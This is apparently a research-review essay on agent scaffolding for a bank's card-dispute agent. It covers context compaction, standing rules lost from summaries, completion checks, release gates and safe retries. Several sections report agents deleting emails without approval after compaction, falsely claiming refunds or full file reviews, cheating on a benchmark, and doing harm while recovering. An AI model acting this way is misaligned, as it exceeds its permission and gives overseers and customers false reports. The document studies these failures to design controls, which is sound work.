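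Tool results often take up more of the context window than instructions do. A search of a customer's card payments might return 300 rows when the model needs only four. To keep the other rows out of the context window, a developer can build a fixed filter into the tool, or the model can write a short program that calls the tool and prints only the rows it needs.

Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports a test of filtering by the model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are deliberately hard to find online. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 45.3% of the questions correctly with ordinary search and 61.6% when it could filter the results with its own code. Sonnet 4.6 went from 33.3% to 46.6%. The models had no other tools in either condition. On a second benchmark, whose questions each have many correct answers, both models gained about 7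 points. With filtering, the models used 24% fewer input tokens on average, but Opus 4.6 still cost more to run, presumably because of the code it wrote. Anthropic's search tool now filters by default.

These are a company's results for its own product, but the gains are large and appear with both models. A search agent that discards the right page misses one answer. In a dispute, a filter that keeps only rows with the hotel's name would drop a refund sent under the name of the hotel's payment company, and the model would not see the row that proves its filter wrong. The bank could let the model choose the filter and still have code show the model every recent credit to the card.

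### Shortening old turns

Even a well-filtered transcript can outgrow the context window. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) distinguishes three remedies: masking, which drops text, such as old tool results, by a fixed rule; summarising; and compaction methods that a model learns in training. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI summarise by default. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure: when the window is 90% to 95% full, the scaffolding asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the transcript, and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that in later steps the model no longer receives anything the summary omitted.

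Code triggers compaction, but the model writes the summary, and some models do this much better than others. With the same compaction setup, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are probably better at searching too, so their summaries probably don't account for the whole gap. Still, Sonnet 4.5's failure to improve with a larger budget suggests that its summaries carried too little useful information from one context window to the next.

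Some researchers have also let the model decide when to compact. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models had a tool that replaces any stretch of the transcript with a summary the model writes. The researchers compared this with scaffolding that compacts automatically at 80% of the context limit. The models had to answer 90 questions from a large collection of documents on US government finances. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% when it managed its own context, up from 21% with automatic compaction. Kimi K3 scored about the same under both methods but processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context. The gains shrank as the limit increased. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with the tool than with automatic compaction until the limit was large. It used the tool in only 4% of tasks,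 and when the scaffolding warned it that space was running out, it mostly submitted an answer instead of making room.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *CTXAgent*, found nearly the opposite for the same model. In long programming sessions, Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times, each time after finishing a task. It succeeded about as often as it did in Claude Code and cost 34% less than the cheapest Claude Code setting they tried. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Devoto and colleagues told the models to consider compacting only when the window was 85% full, while Busch and colleagues told them to compact after completing a substantial piece of work. When Devoto's team removed the 85% instruction, Opus began compacting regularly, typically starting when a 128,000-token window was just 16% full.

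That discretion can also be expensive. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed (a twentieth of the normal price for Opus 5.5), but any edit to the transcript makes them process everything after it again at full price. In Busch and colleagues' longest session, GPT-6.1 Sol compacted so often and wrote such long summaries that the run cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 in Codex, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 never compacted.

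The timing of compaction seems to matter little when the context window is large. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold for automatic compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex lost accuracy on one benchmark when the scaffolding compacted early. Most card disputes are probably short enough that the bank can leave the timing to code.

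### Notes, variables and a permanent log

Each new summary replaces the last one, so facts needed over a long period have to be stored outside the context window. The simplest place is a folder where the model keeps notes. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on a variant of BrowseComp rose from 60.4% to 67.2% with such a folder. The quality of the notes again depends on the model. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, the older Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. By the same point, Opus 4.6 had written ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

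Code can store facts as typed variables instead. Luo and colleagues built STAGE's shared memory this way, giving each variable a set structure and scope. For the dispute agent, the variables might include the date the customer reported the charge and the total refunded so far. Replacing one summary with another can't alter these values, and a guard can test them. But the designer must anticipate each variable, so there won't be one for an unexpected detail such as a room that smelled of smoke. A sensible design would use variables for the facts the rules mention and free-form notes for the rest.

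Stored facts can also become outdated. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes Matrix, a system whose code records the source and version of each fact and rule, along with the work that relied on it. When a rule changes, the code marks only the dependent work as stale. In a small test, the agent had to redo 3 tasks, compared with 18 if it had started again. Salas acknowledges that if the model accepts the wrong policy as applicable, the log preserves the mistake.

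Notes, variables and summaries all require somebody to decide now what the agent will need later. Anthropic's engineers consider this the basic weakness of compaction, because it is hard to know which details future turns will need. Their hosted agent service therefore keeps a permanent log of the session outside the window:

1. The scaffolding adds every event to the log as it happens.
2. Compaction shortens the text in the window and leaves the log unchanged.
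3. If the agent needs an earlier detail, it requests a slice of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.
4. The scaffolding can trim or rearrange that slice before it enters the window.

This is a compromise in which code guarantees that nothing disappears and the model chooses what to look at again. The engineers also kept storage separate from context management because they couldn't predict what later models would need. For example, the context resets they had added for Sonnet 4.5 turned out to be useless for Opus 4.5.

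There is little evidence so far that such a log improves results. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark. The agents' own work was already on disk, though, so they may have had little left to recover. Devoto and colleagues also archived whatever the models compacted. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive after at least 19% of its compactions, Kimi K3 after 7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3%.

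A log also helps only if the model detects that something is missing. If a customer asks about a charge in March and the summary covers only April, the gap is obvious. But if the summary has dropped an instruction not to cancel her card yet, nothing in the window would prompt the model to look for it.

### How rules drop out of the window

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, May 2026) studied the loss of rules directly. One test used seven workflows, including customer refunds, purchasing and the export of staff data. Each combined trusted rules with ordinary material such as messages and logs. Software called an assembler had to fit both into a fixed number of tokens before the model's next action. The test checked whether the assembled text still contained rules equivalent to the originals.

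| Space in tokens | Workflows in which the rules survived |
|---|---|
| 96 | 0 of 7 |
| 160 | 0 of 7 |
| 320 | 1 of 7 |
| 512 | 7 of 7 |

These figures are for assemblers that treated rules like any other text. An assembler that copied in the active rules word for word preserved them.

The budgets are tiny compared with a modern context window, so the test shows what happens when space runs out but not how often it does. Santos-Grueiro then took recorded histories from two widely used agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and measured the pressure on the window as

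ρ = tokens of ordinary material / tokens available for it

Above ρ = 1, the material no longer fits. In the original recordings, ρ never exceeded 0.113. The study replayed the histories at ρ values from 0.5 to 3, with a rule placed either in a protected part of the prompt or in an early message. The protected rule always survived. OpenHands kept the early-message rule up to ρ = 0.75, but from ρ = 1 it always dropped or weakened the rule when enforcing the limit. One AutoGen setting preserved the early-message rule in only 15% of cases even at ρ = 0.5.

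Reserving space for rules works only if they all fit. In 25 of 48 overload cases, an assembler that copied in as many active rules as it could left the model running with an incomplete set. When the assembler first checked whether the whole set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. A bank would probably prefer a stopped case, which an employee can finish, to one that continues with only some of its rules.

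### Task material and governing rules

These results suggest that the model can manage a task's material while code keeps the rules in its context. The best test is to track both through the same compactions, as Salle and colleagues did. One of their benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild a program from scratch and forbids copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the existing program. These rules appear only in the first message. Scores barely depended on how often the scaffolding compacted the context. However, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

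Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real programming sessions, from which they extracted 269 user instructions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. The model can also recover much of what it was building by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

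It is less clear how often an agent breaks a rule that is missing from its summary. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. When a message asked it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept the rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar split across five models, with agents breaking the rule in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

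Other experiments found no such harm. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials with five models, and the rules were missing or damaged in 20 of the trials. No model proposed a forbidden action in any trial, though the tool descriptions still hinted at the rules. Some of Salle and colleagues' agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so forgotten rules can't explain why they started.

Chen's results may explain part of the disagreement. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for rules against things most models already refuse to do, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A model trained to be careful can behave correctly without being told the second kind of rule, but it has no way to work out the first kind, which includes the bank's $500 limit.

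The strongest evidence for leaving rules to the model comes from Busch and colleagues. They told seven models to preserve standing instructions whenever the models compacted their context, and six followed those instructions in more than 99% of replies in mixed sessions. In harder sessions, the rate was between 80% and 99%. But their example is a rule to end every reply with a reference code, which a model can pick up again from its own recent replies. It couldn't recover a ban on something that comes up once in a hundred turns this way, because its recent replies wouldn't show the ban.

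Models also differ widely in how many rules they keep when summarising. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 of the three programming rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Chen found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the one acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by a DeepSeek model. A bank that has a cheaper model write the summaries should therefore test whether that model keeps the rules, as well as testing task success. Future models may keep rules reliably, but the bank has little reason to wait for them, because reinserting the rules after every compaction took about 47 tokens in Chen's tests and eliminated the violations.

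The evidence supports the distinction between task material and rules, but the deciding factor is whether the agent would notice that something was missing and could find it again. This usually separates the two, but not always. A customer's remark that she has already complained to the hotel is task material, yet it may exist only in the conversation. A rule in the system message is already safe if the scaffolding preserves that message. Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there, compared with a 50-point increase for the same rules in a user's message.

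Rules that a user gives during a conversation are harder to protect because code can't recognise them. If the customer asks the bank not to cancel her card until the new one arrives, a model has to identify this as a standing instruction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any such instruction to a list, which code then attached to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, while summaries alone kept 1% to 12%. When a model then had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that didn't, its accuracy rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

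A model may break a rule even when it can see the rule. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction in the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The bank therefore needs a guard for the $500 limit. If that guard is a second model that relies on the conversation, it should read the permanent log, because the acting model's summary may have lost the instruction the guard has to check.

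Entries in the list can also become outdated. The customer may call back after finding a charge she doesn't recognise and ask for the card to be cancelled at once. If the list can only grow, her old instruction will still be included in every prompt to the model, so each entry needs a version and a way to retire it, as in Salas's records.

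## Checking results, stopping and recovering from failure

The dispute agent's statement that it has refunded $84 comes from the same model that may have failed to make the refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, including 1,730 in which the agent failed. In its last message, the agent claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. In one case it told a customer that $686 was being refunded to her card, but the database had no record of the refund. False claims occurred in only about 6% of all conversations, but those customers had no reason to complain until the money failed to arrive.

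The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The rate was 3% in telecom, where customers could test the repair on their own phones. This may have discouraged false claims, but Advani had data from only one such domain.

Agents also misreport how much work they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files that fitted easily in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

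### Comparing the claim with the record

Smyth and colleagues could measure this because the software around each agent had logged every tool call. Scaffolding can make the same comparison during a run, before it accepts that the work is finished. For a refund, a completion check might work as follows:

1. It looks up the refund in the payment system, because the agent's own notes could repeat the model's mistake.
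2. It compares the amount, the card and the case number with the refund the bank approved.
3. It counts the matching payments. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, cite a finding that the scoring code of τ²-bench accepts a duplicated refund, which a count would catch.
4. It reads the payment's status, since a payment service can accept a request and reject it an hour later.
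5. It closes the case if everything matches. Otherwise it tells the model what is wrong, for example that no refund is on file.

For a programming agent, the equivalent is to run the tests instead of accepting the model's report that they pass. Macedo likewise recommends using ordinary code to detect any difference between what the agent reports and the actual state.

A second model that reads only the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones and scored them by how often they rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 64%, and giving the models the full task specification did not help. They tended to take confident wording as evidence that the task was complete. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 83%, but when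 it flagged one in ten conversations, half of those flags were false alarms. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. But the bank can check the outcome with a database query, so it has little reason to ask any model.

### A right answer under the wrong rule

Code can confirm that $84 reached the right card, but not that the hotel owed it.

| Subject | What code can check | What needs judgement |
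|---|---|---|
| Refund | One payment of the approved amount went to the right card | Whether the decision to pay was fair |
| Evidence | The required documents are on file | Whether they support the customer's account |
| Rule | The cited rule is in force and comes from the right department | Whether it applies to this case |
| Message | The amount in the message matches the payment | Whether the explanation would mislead the customer |

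The third row matters even when the outcome is correct. Salas tested agents on five invented policy cases, three times each. An agent that searched the records and then acted chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited a record that didn't govern the case, such as a research note with no authority. With Matrix, the agent made a separate model call to decide which records applied whenever it flagged a case as needing a ruling, and all 15 runs were correct and properly grounded. When the call was required for every case, the agent relied on an irrelevant exception in two runs, so this extra step can also fail.

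A bank should care about this because an agent that issues the right refund for the wrong reason may get later refunds wrong. For example, an agent that repays the hotel charge under an expired travel promotion will refuse the next customer who did not qualify for that promotion. The problem seems common. Advani cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the τ-bench runs that the benchmark scored as successes.

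Salas also tested whether an agent that reviews its own plan still needs an outside check. The task, approving a new supplier, involved six obligations, and the test supplied invalid evidence for one of them. The agent's plan was correct after its own review, yet in all three runs it accepted its own unsupported claim that the work was complete. Matrix rejected the evidence, identified what was missing, and closed the case only after verifying a second attempt. The test shows that the mechanism works in one invented case, but it doesn't measure how often a business would need it.

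A check can also perfectly enforce a bad definition of "complete". Matrix has a rule that stops a decision when a required type of source is missing. In 120 runs on complete cases that Salas had written, the rule never wrongly stopped a decision. On 30 new cases prepared separately from the rule, it stopped all 23 incomplete ones but also all seven complete ones. A bank should therefore test its completion checks on case files that the people who wrote the checks have never seen.

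### Stopping rules, retry limits and release gates

A completion check needs other controls around it, because the model may never propose to finish, or may fail the check repeatedly.

| Control | What triggers it | What follows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stop | A response without a tool call | The run ends | The model stops too early, or carries on after reaching the goal |
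| Turn, time or spending limit | The count reaches the cap | Code ends the run and passes the case on | It cuts off a run that was nearly finished, or lets a loop use up the whole allowance |
| Completion check | The model proposes to finish | Code closes the case or returns what is missing | It accepts a wrong result that fits the test, or keeps rejecting a good one |
| Retry limit | An action fails | The agent tries again up to the cap, then an employee takes over | The agent repeats an action that had worked, or gives up during a brief outage |
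| Release gate | A result is ready for use | Code releases it, withholds it or orders more checks | It releases a wrong result that passed, or withholds a valid one |

Models that decide for themselves when to stop sometimes stop too early and sometimes fail to stop. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports both failures in agents that move around and act in an environment. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report reaching the goal only four times. In other failed runs, the agent reported success after making no progress.

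A turn limit stops an agent that wanders like this, but reaching the limit doesn't show whether the work is done, so it should produce a distinct outcome. When an agent runs out of retries, Matrix passes the case to a person and keeps the unfinished obligation on record instead of accepting the last attempt. In the dispute service, a case that reaches the limit should go to an employee with a list of what is outstanding, such as a refund the bank has approved but not paid.

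### Seven policies for releasing results

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, compared release gates on two scientific workflows. One recalculates figures from a published table about genetic analysis software, and the other simulates an epidemic. In each workflow, a shared first step leads to two branches that produce one output each. The researchers prepared 60 test instances, with 120 outputs, and introduced faults into most of them, such as outdated inputs and silent numerical errors. They ran every policy on the same instances and judged the outputs with separate code that the policies had no access to.

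| Policy | Valid outputs delivered, of 120 | Wrong outputs released | Mean cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks, stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Run all checks, stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Repair by fixed rules, with extra checks only on a warning sign | 83 | 37 | 11.1 |
| Estimate risk from the output's own record | 51 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Estimate risk from that record and earlier steps | 100 | 0 | 19.7 |
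| Repair by fixed rules, with extra checks on every candidate | 112 | 0 | 25.2 |
| Repair by fixed rules, with extra checks at random | 101 | 3 | 21.8 |

Stopping only the affected branch delivered 16 more valid outputs than stopping everything, without releasing any wrong ones. For example, if a customer disputes a hotel charge and a parking charge together, a missing hotel record doesn't have to delay the parking refund.

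All 37 wrong outputs passed the compulsory checks. The fixed rules triggered extra checks only if a compulsory check found an error at least half as large as the permitted tolerance, which never happened. Running the extra checks every time removed all the wrong outputs but more than doubled the policy's cost.

The risk policies were meant to reduce that cost by estimating the probability *p* that an output was wrong. The researchers assigned a cost of 30 units to leaving a request without a valid output, and 150 more to releasing a wrong one. Releasing an output therefore had an expected cost of 180*p*, against 30 for withholding it, so the gate released an output only when *p* was below 1/6. At the bank, a withheld case takes $8 of an employee's time, and a wrong release also loses the full payment. The same formula then gives a threshold of about 9% for an $84 refund and 1.3% for a $600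 refund.

The better risk policy ran 31% fewer extra checks than the policy that checked everything, but delivered 12 fewer valid outputs. It's unclear whether the risk estimates helped select the right outputs to check, because random checking at nearly the same volume let through only three wrong outputs, too few to rule out chance. The risk policy that didn't account for earlier steps was safe mainly because it withheld so many outputs, including all 20 from the fault-free instances of the table workflow.

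In 540 further runs, three language models chose repairs and reviewed outputs before release. None improved on the policy it worked under. The reviewers approved all 846 candidates they saw, including 132 that were wrong. But the software consulted a reviewer only when it had recorded no problem, and the prompt instructed the reviewer to approve in that situation, so the experiment can't show whether a model would make a useful reviewer.

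The results therefore don't fully support the title's claim that structure matters more than intelligence, though they do show that a gate is only as good as its checks. Acharya and colleagues designed both the faults and the checks meant to find them, and they added the last two policies in the table after seeing the other results. In a bank, the checks would also face errors that nobody had anticipated.

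### A refund whose reply never arrives

Suppose the dispute agent requests the $84 refund, the payment service pays it, and the connection drops before the reply comes back. The scaffolding registers only a timeout. If it sends the request again, the customer may receive $168.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 2,880 trials with two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the reply to a successful action disappeared, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials that they had completed without the fault. Agents that simply retried up to three times duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

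The scaffolding can avoid a second payment if it prepares before sending the first:

1. It gives the refund an identifier tied to the disputed transaction, and writes the identifier and the amount to the permanent log.
2. It sends the refund with that identifier, and the request times out.
3. It asks the payment service for a receipt under the same identifier.
4. If the service returns a receipt for $84, the scaffolding records it and gives it to the model as the result of the original call. The refund is complete, and nobody sends anything again.
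5. If the service has no receipt, the scaffolding resends the refund under the same identifier, provided that the service pays each identifier only once.
6. If the service offers neither a lookup nor that protection, the scaffolding stops and asks an employee to find out what happened.

Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, tested recovery of this kind in four pairs of runs. Each pair compared AZOWL, a system for managing agents, with an application built on LangGraph as they delivered a report to a mock service. In two of the pairs, the experimenter waited until the service had recorded the delivery, held back the reply, shut down the program waiting for it, and started a new one from the saved state. When the service offered a lookup, both systems recovered the original receipt with a single query. When it didn't, both stopped for a person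 to reconcile the records. Neither delivered the report twice. Each system ran only once in each condition, so the test shows that the procedure can work but not how often it fails. The LangGraph application did as well as AZOWL, so the results give no reason to prefer AZOWL.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested the limits of a lookup on a much larger scale, with 25,930 runs on simulated services. The six strongest models usually checked before retrying. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%, because the lookup found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests went through.

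More careful checking can't solve this. Suppose an agent will always retry within ten minutes if it finds no receipt. If the original request takes eleven minutes, every lookup until then returns the same result as if the request had never arrived, so the agent retries either way. Waiting works only if the bank knows how long a request can take. In Li's tests, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs when requests took 90 seconds. When the delay could be anything up to two hours, a one-hour wait did so in only 84%.

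An *idempotency key* removes the need to wait. It is the identifier from step 1, used with a service that guarantees to act on it only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes it as the common practical solution. If the first request arrives after the retry, the service recognises the key and does nothing more. In Li's tests, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs when every simulated service accepted keys. This evidence comes from actions such as charges and emails, because a repeated refund has no further effect in Li's billing service even without a key. A key helps only if the service supports it. In Sah and colleagues' tests, keys raised recovery on wire transfers from 65% to 100%, but retries still duplicated the action every time in five workflows whose services had no such protection.

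Code, rather than the model, should assign the key. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, an older open model gave a new identifier to an operation it had already performed, so the key could not prevent a duplicate. Stronger models did better in Li's tests, where most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key.

The code must also base the key on something that distinguishes a repeated operation from a new one with the same contents. Trofimov and Novikov considered treating any two calls with matching contents as the same operation. Of 30 runs where an agent had done harm while recovering, this rule would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18. But in 30 runs it would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, a hotel that overcharged a customer for two identical rooms owes two refunds of $84, and a key based on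 the card and the amount would block the second.

### Recovery by code and recovery by the model

Anthropic's hosted agent service divides recovery between code and the model, Claude. The model's programs run in a container separate from the scaffolding. If the container fails, the scaffolding catches the failure and passes it to Claude as a tool error. Claude decides whether to try again, and code can then build a new container from a standard recipe. If the scaffolding itself crashes, Claude can't help, because nothing is left to call it. Code starts a new copy of the scaffolding, which reads the session log and resumes from the last event.

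This division is sensible for most work because rebuilding a container is the same job every time, while the next step depends on what the agent was doing. The model can rerun a calculation, choose a simpler method, or use an answer it already has.

Recovery is riskier when the failed program had already changed something outside the container. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's program failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent then carried on. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery did harm. Twenty of the 30 repeated an earlier action, four deleted something the user wanted to keep, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs used older or smaller models. Still, a third of the harmful recoveries involved no repetition, so idempotency keys would not have prevented them. The guards on individual actions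 have to stay active during recovery.

Recovery by code has the same weakness if the code doesn't first check whether an action has already happened. If the last event in the log is a refund request with no result, the restarted scaffolding can't determine from the log whether the money was sent. Li also tested software that automatically retried failed requests without telling the model. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated actions before the model could check them.

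A scaffolding message intended to help can make recovery worse. Li added a guard that told the model the guard would verify the outcome before allowing a repeated request. When requests were still in progress, the share of runs in which GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help fell from 12% to 3%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard couldn't detect those requests either. For a refund that times out, the scaffolding should therefore tell the model that the outcome is unknown, not that the payment failed or that a check will determine the outcome.

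## What the agent no longer knows when scaffolding acts for it

When code in the scaffolding fetches records, blocks a payment or retries a failed search, the only information available to the model about that step is what the code adds to its context window. After a refund request times out, for example, the model has only the scaffolding's note about the payment. Human-factors researchers have long studied a similar problem in people, who tend to lose track of a job when a machine does part of it.

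### What people lose when a machine takes over

Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who run an industrial process by hand remember their predictions and decisions about it rather than the raw readings. This mental picture of the process takes time to build, so operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who only supervises automatic controls has no such picture. If the controls fail and she has to act quickly, she will have very little information, and conditions will probably be unusual because something has just gone wrong.

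Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a controller that compensates for a leak holds the readings steady until the leak is too large to correct, so the operator sees no early warning. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Researchers describe a person in this position as *out of the loop*. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris found that people lost *situational awareness* as automation increased. Situational awareness means knowing the current state of a task, what that state means and what is likely to follow. People stayed more aware and were better able to take over with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation.

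Later experiments disagreed with one another. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning later re-examined. Their paper *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* describes how Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues did this ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They ranked the two or more designs in each experiment from least to most automated, counting a design as more automated if the machine decided more by itself or took over later stages of the work. They also ranked the designs by their results, treating two as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

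| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

They call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. The evidence on awareness is the most mixed, with five experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two finding a gain. The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, the third of the four stages of automation. Among the six experiments that compared designs on either side of that line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure comes from few experiments, but a plausible explanation is that people who choose each action themselves have to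 keep up with the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning had objected that most participants in earlier studies were students. They tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator, with a system that helped the crews carry out procedures at varying degrees of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they report that awareness rose with more automation and that they found no effect of the degree of automation on performance after a failure.

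Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this study never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the system that helped the crews kept working, so more help of this kind might well improve the response to a fault. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance.

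Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the trade-off holds for complex work, which seems right. The trade-off has reasonable support in simple tasks, but this study did not test what happens to experts when the automation itself breaks.

### What carries over to a model

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), drawing on Endsley and Kiris, gives three causes of being out of the loop: poor vigilance and misplaced trust, poor feedback from the automation, and lower engagement with the task. A model doesn't get bored or lose its skills, but poor feedback can affect it more than it affects a person. An operator who distrusts a gauge can go and inspect the pump, while a model can check the reading only through its context window and tools.

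*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines scaffolding using a procedure *C* that selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history the model sees. The model's response is a sample from a probability distribution that depends on this selected text. So if two states *s* and *s′* produce the same text, meaning *C*(*s*) = *C*(*s′*), the model will respond to both with the same probabilities.

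If the scaffolding's code writes "no refund on file" both when a search finds nothing and when the search fails to run, no model can tell from that text which happened. The model can find out only if it has a tool that would reveal the difference.

Lower engagement also takes a different form in a model than in a human operator. An action and its result normally enter the transcript when the model chooses the action, but when code chooses it, they enter only if a developer has arranged for that. However, a model given a full record of work it didn't do can read it in one model call, whereas Bainbridge's operators needed up to half an hour to catch up.

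Unlike the argument about identical text, the claim that a model will recover worse from failures if its scaffolding normally does more is based on an analogy with people. To test it, researchers would have to let code perform a duty, break the code partway through, and compare the model's recovery with that of a model that had performed the duty from the start. The agent experiments described below instead change what the model sees, so they test only part of the claim.

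### Steps and repairs that the model never saw

*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2026) tested whether different scaffolding changes how the same model understands a task. The study used eight small programming problems and six kinds of scaffolding. One kind showed the model everything in raw form. The others organised the error messages, blocked risky steps, recorded repairs, checked only some steps, or skipped resource-intensive checks. The model used what each version showed it to forecast how the task would develop over several steps, including likely failures, constraints and the best next action. Yi and Song then measured how far each forecast differed from the one made with the raw version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

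Differences in constraints and recommended actions were close to 1 after a single forecast step, so that part of the measure is probably too strict to be useful. The parts covering the state of the task, likely failures and numerical estimates differed by 0.13 to 0.26. It would help to know how much two runs with the same scaffolding differ. Still, the differences do seem related to behaviour. With recommended actions sorted into six broad types, disagreement was 0.28 among the quarter of pairs with the most similar forecasts and 0.60 among the quarter with the least similar.

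Spelling out each failure and its repair had the largest effect of any single change to the log. With the scaffolding that recorded repairs, the model's forecasts initially differed from those of the raw version by 0.15. The more detailed log raised the difference to 0.34, even though it gave the model more of the information that the raw version had seen. Yi and Song interpret the increase as previously hidden disagreement. Their experiment doesn't compare the forecasts with actual outcomes, so it can't show whether the detailed log made the model's picture more accurate. The same log had almost no effect on a second set of tasks.

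At the bank, silent repairs could hide a fault, as Bainbridge described. Suppose the service that stores card records becomes unreliable, and code retries each search until it works. The model gets only the successful results, so it has no reason to collect early the records it will need later. When the service stops responding, the model gets its first sign of the problem halfway through a case. A note that the last search took four attempts would have let it fetch the remaining records sooner or warn the customer about a delay.

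The scaffolding can also restrict the model to one part of a case. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes a planning agent in which code handles most of the task and the model's responsibility is "sparse, gated, and bounded". A model that the code calls only occasionally may know little about how the case reached its current state.

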